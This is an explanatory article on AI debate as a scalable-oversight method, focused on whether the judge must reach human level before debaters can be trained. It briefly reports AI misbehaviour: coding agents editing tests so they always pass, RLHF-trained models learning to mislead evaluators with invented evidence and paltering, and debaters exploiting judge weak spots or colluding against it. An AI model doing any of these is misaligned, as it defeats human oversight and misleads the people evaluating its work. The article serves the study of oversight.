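# The bootstrapping problem in AI debate: must the judge reach human level before debaters can be trained?

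## How does debate training work, and what does the judge do?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who supervise them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for answers to a question. A judge reads the argument and picks a winner. The verdict serves as the training reward, so training makes the debaters more likely to argue in ways that win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the idea at OpenAI. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided.

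### Where human feedback runs out

Many goals are hard to write down as a formula, so developers usually rely on human judgment instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare samples of a system's behaviour, and training pushes the system towards what they prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. About an hour of such comparisons was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. People had to recognise a good backflip, but nobody had to demonstrate one or work out how to score it.

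Irving and colleagues distinguish tasks that a person can demonstrate, harder tasks that a person can only recognise as done well, and the hardest tasks, where a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even with an explanation. People already have difficulty checking the work of AI agents. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of coding systems that edit the tests so that they always pass, and argues that even an expert would struggle to evaluate such an agent's full output directly.

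Beyond that point, training on human approval still rewards answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect by having people check models' answers before and after this kind of training. The evaluators had three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten minutes for a computer program. After the models were trained, evaluators approved their programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs, and from 42.9% to 58.5% in one of the passage-reading set-ups, where guessing between the two options would give 50%. Without being trained to deceive, the models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' simple tests.

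The models were small and the evaluators hurried, so the figures do not apply to every case. But people usually give feedback in a hurry, and later work found the same pattern with other measures. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. It also found that empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with true statements) became more common in a test with a marketplace setting.

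One way to help the evaluator is to have another AI system point out flaws in the answer. But the criticism may be flawed too, and a person who could not judge the answer may be unable to judge the criticism. Somebody then has to criticise the criticism. Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by letting this exchange continue until the dispute reaches something the person can settle.

### The rules of the game

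In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

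The judge follows instructions in ordinary language. In the paper's example, the winner is the debater "who said the most useful true thing".

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge is inclined to agree with him. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence isn't enough to end it, since the judge may have felt sure of Bali before being reminded of the passport.

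The judge never hears most of what could be said about Alaska and Bali, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers. If Alice drops her case for Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The possible arguments and replies form a tree far too large to show anybody, and a debate follows a single branch of it. That branch is informative only because strong opponents chose it. In the version in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), the debater for Alaska has no reply to the point about expedited passports, and Bali wins. If that debater was good at predicting which lines of argument would succeed, and this was the best it could find, the judge has some reason to think the others would have failed too.

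The story is an odd picture of skilled play. In *AI Safety via Debate*, a forum discussion of the 2018 paper, one reader asked why Alice would bring up the passport if she knew that a strong answer was available. Irving agreed that the example was "overly simple". A well-trained Alice would foresee the whole exchange and name Bali at the start, and so would Bob. Irving replied that once both debaters have given the same true answer, the rest of the game hardly matters. The passport arguments then serve as a threat, because a debater who gave a worse answer would face them.

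This is also why the finished system doesn't need to debate. Debate is meant to shape the system's answers during training, so a user can later ask a question and take the first answer.

(Some researchers use the word "debate" for something else. In "multi-agent debate" several models discuss a question and vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, keep that apart from debate before a judge, which is the subject here.)

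### Why honesty is supposed to win

Debate is a zero-sum game, in which one debater gains whatever the other loses, so neither benefits from covering for the other's mistakes. Debaters train by self-play, in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go and chess. Because the same model argues both sides, the opponents are roughly equal in strength, and each faces a harder opponent as the other improves. The hope is that training ends at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy.

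A zero-sum game between equally able debaters could just as well produce two skilled liars as two honest debaters. Debate training therefore depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater who lies will lose to an equally able opponent who exposes the lie, and at equilibrium both will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

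Their informal experiments with people show how this might happen. Two players could see a photograph that the judge could not. One said truthfully that it showed a cat, and the other had to maintain that it was a dog. The honest player might say that the centre of a small rectangle was the cat's green eye, and the liar might reply that it was a blade of grass. But then there should also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar has to invent something further. Each lie has to fit the surrounding facts, and the honest player chooses which details to challenge. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player is allowed to reveal.

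The paper's one formal experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns revealing pixels, one honest and the other committed in advance to a particular wrong digit, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, though, and most of the lies worth worrying about are of other kinds. The result is evidence that debate can help a weak judge when rivals choose which true information to reveal, but the experiment didn't test how a judge would handle fluent false arguments.

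Irving and colleagues say that the claim is empirical and has to be tested in each setting. They also doubt whether training would settle at the equilibrium even if the claim were true. Two debaters might both learn to be honest and then forget, through lack of practice, how to expose a lie. The first to lie again could then beat the other. Self-play has worked well in board games, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees it will settle on the best strategy.

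Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie also depends partly on the judge, because a refutation succeeds only if it convinces the judge. Even a sound rebuttal fails if the judge cannot follow it or does not want to hear it.

### What the judge contributes

One of the judge's two jobs is to supply the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this from Google DeepMind. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and the judge then votes eight times on whether her final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The rewards from the votes always sum to 1, which creates the same incentives as a zero-sum game. A single model plays both parts and is trained on the results of both. It learns only from these votes, apart from penalties for bad formatting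 and excess length.

Nobody gives the debaters a separate definition of a good answer, so in practice it is also the judge who defines one, by preferring some answers over others when following its instructions. Even seemingly minor instructions therefore matter a great deal. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission, since otherwise debaters would guess confidently when a question is too hard to answer. They want the judge to punish misleading statements once the opponent has exposed them. They also want a debater to lose over a single exposed flaw, even if that debater made other, more appealing points, and they concede that human judges may find this unnatural.

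Any weakness in the judge also becomes part of the standard. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier: a judge who gives up a bias when someone points it out may reach better verdicts than they could alone, but a judge who enjoys having the bias confirmed will train debaters to confirm it.

Three different things can fill the judge's seat, and results obtained with one do not automatically hold for another.

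**A human judge** was the original ideal, because the aim is to match human goals and people are the authority on those. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on scientific and technical topics outside their expertise, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of a strong model raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one assigned answer did not help. But a judge who is right 57.6% of the time on two-option questions still gives a very noisy reward. People are also slow and expensive. Training needs a great many attempts at a task, and a single attempt by a modern AI agent can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

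**A learned judge** is a model trained to predict human verdicts. The method comes from the backflip experiment. Christiano and colleagues could not afford to have people watch everything the robot did, so they trained a second network, the reward predictor, on the comparisons that people had made. The predictor gives each clip a score r, and the scores imply a probability that a person would prefer the first clip to the second:

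P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The robot then trains on the predictor's scores, and people need to see less than 1% of its behaviour. Irving and colleagues propose the same arrangement for debate, with people judging some debates and a predictor judging most. Anyone can check the predictor by giving it and a person the same debate and comparing their verdicts. Irving and colleagues add that the predictor need not be as clever as the debaters. This relies on an important assumption, which they state in half a sentence, that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

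**A prompted language model** is a general-purpose model, not trained on human verdicts on debates, that receives the transcript and instructions for deciding who won. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model than the debaters, and kept it unchanged throughout training. In a companion post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect future AI systems to learn from judges of this sort, with each generation of models helping to train the next. People would write and revise the rules and audit the results instead of judging individual debates. This is cheap and practical, but the standard for a good answer then comes from what the model learned in its earlier training. Such judges also don't respond to debate as people do. When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges without assigning them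 any prior belief, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may be due to chance.

Debaters learn from the judge's verdicts, so training can't start without a judge, whether human or AI. If people are too slow to judge most debates, an AI system has to do it. That system must follow arguments on difficult questions roughly as well as a competent person and judge them by the right criteria. The bootstrapping problem is that building such a system looks like a large part of what debate was supposed to solve.

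## Why might a human-level judge have to come first?

Irving himself raised the bootstrapping problem in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He said that if the judge has to reach human level before anyone can train a debater, developers must first "solve value alignment for training the judge", which means getting the judge to act on human values. Only then would they have a way to align the debater. He called the question unresolved and thought it also affected some other methods of scalable oversight.

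Irving gave only the core of the argument. The full set of steps below is a reconstruction:

1. Debaters learn how to argue only from the judge's verdicts.
2. Training needs far more verdicts than people can give.
3. A learned judge therefore has to give most of them.
4. The learned judge has to agree with people about the arguments that strong debaters make, because those are the arguments it will reward or punish.
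5. Agreeing with people about such arguments takes roughly human-level understanding.
6. Somebody therefore has to build a human-level AI judge before training the debaters.

If the judge must reach human level first, developers cannot use debate until they have built a human-level judge. Debate is meant to supervise systems that people cannot supervise unaided, and such a judge is close to being one. Developers would have to align it by some other method, and a method that could do this would reduce the need for debate.

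The first three steps were already part of the plan. In the interview, Irving described first training the learned judge, then training an agent to win its verdict. The objection is that training the judge may be nearly as hard as training the agent.

### How many verdicts can people give?

Suppose training takes a million debates and a person needs ten minutes to judge each one. Judging them all would take 10 million minutes, or about 167,000 hours. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years.

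The million is only a round number for illustration. The ten minutes come from *Writeup*, a progress report on experiments in which people debated tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Judges had at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide, and the target was for them to be right more than 90% of the time.

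A large company could afford 83 working years of judging. A thousand judges would finish in about a month and, at $50 an hour, would cost $8.3 million. Shorter debates would cost less. One of the prompts Kenton and colleagues used limits a debater's reply to 150 words, not counting hidden reasoning. If a person could judge such a debate in one minute, judging a million would take a little over eight working years.

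Every new model and every change to the rules requires a new set of verdicts from the judge. Old verdicts also become less useful as the debaters improve, because they concern arguments that the debaters no longer make. A debater that plans ahead also needs verdicts on debates that never take place. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the debaters explored 10,000 possible continuations before each move and used the judge to score every one, so a game of six moves took about 60,000 verdicts. If a person judged debates in words at ten minutes per verdict, the same amount of search would take five working years per game.

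Irving and colleagues also had a commercial worry. Systems that can practise in a simulated world without human input may learn faster than debaters that have to wait for people, even if the result is less safe.

A learned judge greatly reduces the amount of judging people have to do. If they had to judge only 1% of the million debates, roughly the share of the simulated robot's behaviour that they needed to see, those 10,000 debates would take one person about 1,700 hours, or ten months of work. Nobody knows whether 1% would be enough. Two debates may have almost nothing in common, whereas a backflip looks much the same each time. Irving and colleagues expected the judge to need less data than the debaters, but they inferred this from the assumption that judging is easier than debating, so their estimate isn't evidence for that assumption.

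### What the learned judge has to get right

A learned judge could agree with people about most debates and still train debaters badly, because the debaters will look for the cases it gets wrong. In their companion post, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find flaws to exploit unless something in the training prevents it. An opposing debater is supposed to prevent this, but the opponent needs the same judge to recognise the flaw.

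This is why step 4 concerns strong debaters in particular. By the end of training, the debaters will be making arguments that nobody had seen when it started. The learned judge has to predict what people would think of these arguments without any human judgments of them. That is hard to do by recognising familiar patterns, and seems to require following the arguments.

Even a well-qualified person can have difficulty following an argument. Irving described a debate between people about whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The judge had some relevant background but did not know the field. Irving, who was arguing for the true answer, explained the question at the start, and the judge misunderstood him slightly. Nobody noticed the misunderstanding, which lasted for the whole debate and made the honest side look harder to defend than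 it was.

By 2022, in AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving considered it a plain mistake that the original debate design had the judge stay silent until the end. People judging a debate need to ask clarifying questions and say what they currently think, so that the debaters can correct them.

Letting the judge ask questions probably improves the verdicts, but it makes the learned judge harder to build. A silent judge only has to predict who wins, while a judge that takes part also has to ask what a sensible person would ask, when they would ask it. In the forum discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Christiano warned that exactly imitating an expert is generally much harder than solving the task the expert is working on. He was talking about cases with very many possible actions, which include asking questions in ordinary language but not choosing between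 two debaters.

### Three meanings of "human level"

The argument is weaker if "human level" means different things in steps 5 and 6, and the term could have at least three meanings.

"Human-level" could mean that the judge's verdicts on debates are as good as a competent person's. This is a narrow skill, and developers can test for it directly. A system might pass the test and still be unable to run a laboratory, manage a project or come up with a good argument of its own. Passing also does not guarantee correct verdicts, because a perfect copy of the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment would be wrong as often as they were.

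"Human level" could also mean general human ability, so that the judge can do more or less anything a person can do. If judging required that, debate could not begin until AI systems had reached the level at which people start to lose the ability to supervise them. The six steps do not establish this alarming version of the conclusion without a further premise, that only general ability is enough to predict human verdicts. That may be true of a debate about economic policy, where almost any fact about the world could become relevant, but it is much less plausible for a debate about whether a line of algebra contains a mistake.

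The last possibility is that the judge has to be good enough for honest debaters to win, whether or not that is as good as a person. Irving (2019) proposed such a threshold in *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of talk slides. He suggested that debate "gets nowhere or ends in disaster" if the judge is below the threshold, but can align systems much stronger than the judge if the judge is above it. The threshold concerns both reasoning ability and morality. Irving called all this mostly an educated guess, one that Christiano shared. Irving also pointed out that "human level" differs by task, so a model may have passed it on one kind of question and not on another.

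The bootstrapping problem depends heavily on whether people are above the threshold and by how much. If they are far above it, a judge much worse than a person would be good enough to start with. If they are only just above it, a learned judge that falls slightly short of a person could fail completely. If they are below it, even a perfect copy of a human judge won't help.

Irving suspected that people are close to the threshold for judging debates. His reason was historical. Life evolved slowly for about four billion years, and then humans took over the world within some 70,000 years. Perhaps they had just passed a threshold in reasoning, and perhaps judging debates depends on a similar one. Humans would then be only a little above it, because they built a civilisation soon after crossing it. The argument is ingenious but weak, since nobody has shown that the two thresholds are related.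 Irving cautiously concluded that researchers should look for ways to widen the margin between human ability and the threshold, for example by studying how real people judge debates and by giving debates more structure.

### Replies to the argument

Irving and colleagues had in effect answered step 5 before anyone raised the objection. Their answer relies on the disputed assumption that judging is easier than debating and that a learned judge can therefore be less capable than the debaters.

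The reply is not quite enough, because the objection is about the judge's ability relative to humans, not relative to the debaters. If the debaters are far more capable than any human, the judge could be much less capable than them and still have to be at human level. To escape the bootstrapping problem, judging has to be easy enough for a system below human level to do it well.

Irving offered that stronger claim as a hope in the Future of Life Institute interview. He suggested that judging may not be "human level difficult" on many tasks, because checking that one statement in a debate is consistent with the next is easier than doing a long chain of reasoning. He added that the concern was important and that "we don't quite know how it plays out".

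The word "before" is also a weak point in step 6, because debaters are not strong when training begins. In the 2018 paper's proposal, they start from random behaviour, so at first Alice would only have to be better than a random opponent to win. A mediocre judge might be good enough for those debates, as long as somebody improved it before the debaters learned to exploit it. Later in the interview, the host, Lucas Perry, said that the judge and the debaters would need to "scale up together", and Irving agreed. If the judge stays the same while the debaters improve, the argument does show that it has to be at human level from the start. Otherwise, the argument shows only that the judge has to keep up with the debaters, which is still demanding.

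### A weak judge that did come first

The digit experiment followed the order that the bootstrapping argument describes. Irving and colleagues first trained the judge to name a handwritten digit from a few randomly chosen pixels, then stopped training it before the debaters began to choose pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% in the six-pixel game, and from 48.2% to 85.2% in a harder game with four pixels.

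Freezing the judge made sense because training it further during the debates would have required someone to tell it which debater was right. Debate is meant for questions where nobody can do that.

The judge in this experiment had no general ability, so a useful judge does not always have to be a human-level AI. But the experiment avoided most of the difficulties in the six steps. The judge learned from correct labels rather than human verdicts. The six-pixel version trained on 30,000 batches of 128 examples, about 3.8 million in all, which was possible because a computer can easily generate examples by pairing labelled images with fresh random pixels. There is no comparable supply of examples for arguments about medicine or law.

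The debaters did not learn anything either. Their moves came from Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that tries out sequences of moves and spends more time on the promising ones. Because the search could consult the judge without limit, it represented the play of ideally trained debaters. The experiment left open whether real debaters could learn to play that way from a limited number of verdicts.

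The rules also helped the honest player, because the liar had to commit to one false digit. When the liar could win through any mistake the judge made, the honest player's success rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four. Even when the liar had to commit, the search found the judge's weak spots. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but in debates the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. The judge was particularly easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to errors like these, which a debater can exploit repeatedly.

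Some of the improvement in the 2018 paper may have come from consulting the judge many times, and not from the contest between the debaters. A more recent version of the experiment, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, used a judge that saw four of an image's 36 squares, and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser chooses the squares and has no opponent. Against a frozen judge, the adviser's answers became less accurate as it searched harder, by between 3.1% and 22.8% across six sets of images. Accuracy held steady under debate, so the opponent did offer some protection. But debate was never more than 2.9% better than an adviser with no skill at selecting squares, whose results amounted to asking the judge about many random selections and pooling its answers. By contrast, the 2018 paper compared debate with a single random selection.

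The same work also included judges that kept learning from the games and received the correct label after each one. With these judges, debate and consultancy did about equally well. According to the post, this is not a realistic way to train a judge. Real judging depends on people or on models that imitate them, and developers can train such a model only to a limited extent "without introducing new alignment problems". The bootstrapping problem therefore appears even in a toy experiment, because the correct answers that would improve the judge are missing in the cases debate is meant for.

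### What pretraining changed

Quanta Magazine reports that language models in 2018 were too weak to test debate in natural language, which is why Irving, Christiano and Amodei relied on conceptual arguments and a toy example. This weakness made it a pressing question whether to train the judge before the debaters. A judge would have had to learn what words mean, how the world works and what makes an inference valid, all while learning to predict human verdicts.

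Developers now build language models in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and gains a great deal of knowledge and reasoning ability. Developers then train it for a particular role. The same pretrained model can become a debater or a judge, and it has most of what it needs for either role before anyone judges a debate.

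Irving's team was already moving in this direction in 2019. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described the judge's task as reading some text and predicting a number, a standard task for a language model. One model could write both the answer and the counterargument, with the reward reversed for the counterargument. In the AXRP interview three years later, he said he still hadn't implemented the full system, with long debates over many rounds.

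More recent work often still prepares the judge before the debaters, but does so quickly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes training a judge and then training debaters against it, with both starting from language models. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes experiments on competition mathematics in which the judge was a ready-made model that was simply prompted, so nobody had to collect a million human verdicts first. In some runs the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, which is weaker than the debaters. In others it was Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same model as the debaters, which could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly at the start of training. The post assumes that developers would fine-tune such a judge on human verdicts about a "necessarily small" number of debates.

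This weakens step 1, because debaters no longer learn to argue from verdicts alone. It also changes what step 5 requires, because for some kinds of question a model that understands arguments as well as a competent person already exists. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 was more accurate before reading any debate than people were after reading one, although the model and the people worked under different conditions. On questions like those, a judge with human-level understanding has in effect come first, as a by-product of making language models in general.

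Pretraining does not supply a reason to trust the judge's verdicts. A model pretrained on many arguments learns how people argue, including how they argue badly, and a small set of human verdicts has to teach it which arguments should win. The debaters are also pretrained models. Kenton and colleagues point out that debate training has to begin with models that are not already so misaligned that the two debaters would cooperate to fool the judge. So some alignment still has to come first, even where developers do not have to build the ability to judge.

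Training in these experiments changes the debaters but not the judge, so a judge that matches the debaters at the start may not match them after thousands of debates. How soon that becomes a problem depends on how much easier it is to judge an argument than to make one.

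## Is judging a debate easier than taking part in one?

Irving and colleagues expected a learned judge to need less ability than the debaters, because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. They based this assumption on complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computational problems require. The theory supports the assumption surprisingly well, but it measures difficulty in computing steps, which leaves out how hard it is for the judge to learn its job from examples.

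Sudoku can illustrate four separate tasks. Finding an answer means filling in the grid, and checking it means confirming that no row, column or box repeats a digit. Finding the solution can be painstaking, but checking it takes seconds, according to Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026). Arguing a side means persuading a judge that a completed grid is right or wrong while an opponent looks for flaws in every statement. Judging the finished debate can be the easiest of the four tasks. If one debater points out two 7s in the fourth row, the judge only has to look at that row.

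A Sudoku solution doesn't need debate, because anyone can check the whole grid. When people can't check an answer directly, arguing well may take as much ability as finding the answer. Whether a judge can be weaker than the debaters then depends on how much easier it is to judge a debate than to argue in one.

### From checking answers to judging arguments

A computer solves a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Complexity theorists treat such problems as manageable. If the number of steps instead doubles with each added symbol, growing as 2ⁿ, the problem soon takes too many steps to solve in practice. For an input of length 100, n³ is one million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

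P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaws and Sudoku as examples. PSPACE contains the problems it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Everything in NP is also in PSPACE, because a computer can try every possible solution one at a time, reusing the same memory for each.

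Most computer scientists believe these classes differ, but nobody has proved it. P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, according to Axios. OpenAI and Anthropic had just proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this does not settle the original question. If P equals PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge could in principle do without the debaters.

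Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time program, H, that decides whether a claim q is true. They then ask which claims H can decide as the debaters make more statements. In the formulas below, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Statements before the verdict | Formula | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None: the judge answers alone | H(q) | P |
| One, by Alice | ∃x. H(q, x) | NP |
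| Two: Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

Alice needs a statement that Bob can't defeat with a single reply. For example, if a judge can compare any two holiday destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one. Alice names a place, and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so her only safe choice is the best place. Without Bob, the judge would have to compare Alice's suggestion with every other destination.

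Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play gives the right answer in a debate with polynomially many statements. By a textbook result, every PSPACE problem can be expressed as a formula of the kind in the last row. Alice makes the ∃ choices, Bob makes the ∀ choices, and the judge then evaluates H, so Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true.

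The phrase "one can choose" allows a different judge for each problem, designed for that problem. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular judge, such as a person with a page of instructions, will be good enough.

### One false prime

Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers as one example of how little the judge may have to do. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 because she has counted 91, which is 7 × 13.

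Alice also has to state how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong too. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 15 and 11 | 15 and 10 | 51–100 |
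| 51–100 | 6 and 5 | 6 and 4 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 91 |

The judge checks six additions, starting with 15 + 11 = 26, and then tests only one number, 91, to see whether it is prime. Wherever Alice had put the extra prime, the dispute would have ended at a number she was wrong about. If she had answered 25 and defended it honestly, her count for every half Bob disputed would have been correct, and he would have lost.

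Doubling the range adds one split, so a debate about the primes up to a billion takes 30 splits, and one about all numbers of up to 100 binary digits takes 100. Counting those primes directly would take roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a million billion, with the best method Irving and colleagues cite. The judge's final test also remains manageable for large numbers. Three computer scientists in Kanpur showed in 2002 that testing whether a number is prime can be done in polynomial time, as MIT Technology Review recounts.

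Bob has a much harder job than the judge. To know that Alice's 11 is wrong, he has to know that there are 10 primes from 51 to 100, which is the original problem on a smaller range. The theorem assumes that he can do this.

The judge learns that 26 is wrong without learning that 25 is right. A judge who voted for whichever total seemed more plausible would get little help from six sums and one number that isn't prime. The method works because a debater loses when the opponent exposes a false statement, so 25 is the only answer Alice can safely give.

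### Scoring a game of Go

Irving and colleagues regard AlphaZero, which plays the board game Go, as a debate system in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. Moves take the place of statements. If AlphaZero recommends a move, people cannot tell how good it is unless they play about as well as AlphaZero. But two copies of AlphaZero can play on from that move to the end of the game, and a novice can then check that both sides followed the rules and count the score.

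A novice can tell who won a game without being able to tell which moves were mistakes. Similarly, a judge may find it easy to pick the winner of a whole debate even when they can't easily grade its individual statements. This difficulty was a drawback of a variant that Irving and colleagues considered, in which the judge scores each pair of statements separately.

Go has no bootstrapping problem because its written scoring rules serve as the judge, so no system has to learn to judge from examples before players can be trained. Nobody has written comparable rules for deciding which debater said the most useful true thing.

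Some arguments in words come close to this ideal. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. The debaters narrow their disagreement until they both accept three statements and differ only over whether a fourth follows:

1. Taking the left adjoint of the forgetful functor gives the free functor.
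2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
4. There is therefore only one free functor.

A person who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the fourth statement follows. Alice can't move on to another lemma, because she has committed to where the first mistake is.

Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy. They didn't know whether people are good at checking logic full of unfamiliar words, or whether a debater could slip a flaw past both the opponent and the judge. They also thought that although a judge who can follow only three statements at a time can in theory judge a debate of 100, people who work this way may make more mistakes.

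### What if the debaters have limited computing power?

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice, an honest debater might lose because the honest argument takes too much computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side needs only a realistic amount of computation and the judge needs very little. It also models human judgement as a black box, which debaters can consult or predict but cannot read like a program. The 2018 model treated human judgement as a program with no randomness and did not count how often anyone would have to consult a person.

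Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which call for human judgement. The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to win, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. That is not much more than doing the task once.

In the basic version, Alice carries out the task and states her intermediate result at the halfway point. Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they keep halving that part, as they did with the primes. About 20 halvings reduce a million steps to one. Bob can find the mistake because he can carry out the whole task himself and compare the results.

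If the last disputed step calls for human judgement, a person makes that judgement. A longer task requires more halvings, but the debate still ends at a single step, so the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the task.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version for judgements on which people may disagree. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to collect studies, discard any with clear flaws in their methods, keep the randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results. Alice predicts how people would vote on each judgement call. For example, she might discard a study and predict that three-quarters of raters would call it flawed. If Bob objects, raters examine that one study. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three-quarters,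 and otherwise Bob wins.

The number of ratings depends on how fragile the conclusion is, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure with a number K. If the chance of a "yes" on each human judgement changes by at most ε, the chance of a "yes" on the final question changes by less than K × ε. The debate needs on the order of K² ratings, however long the task is. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 judgements and collapses when any one of them changes, K could be close to 1,000 and K² close to a million, so it would be less work to ask people all 1,000 questions.

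A fixed number of ratings can also be very large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol's formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. That formula is there to make the proof work, and a practical version would presumably use far fewer.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles fragile conclusions differently, by letting a debater win by showing that the opponent's argument is fragile. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on must be wrong or fail to support it. Bob can pick one of these papers at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one. If he repeats this ten times, his chance rises to at least 94%, without his knowing in advance which papers are bad. If Alice instead relies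 on 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one overturns the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can win by showing that her argument is this fragile. Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does.

A million debates with one human judgement each would still require a million judgements, so a learned judge might have to make most of them. But it would only need to decide something like whether one study has a clear flaw, which is much easier than following a whole debate about caffeine. If debates did end in questions this simple, the judge could be well below human level in most respects.

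The 2023 theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question that comes up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the debaters' ability. The assumption is a problem for bootstrapping because a system that predicts human judgement that well already has most of what a learned judge needs.

### How much of the debate must the judge read?

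*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work in bits, the 0s and 1s that make up the question and the debate. It defines Debate Query Complexity as the fewest bits a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict, if the honest debater plays well. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the question.

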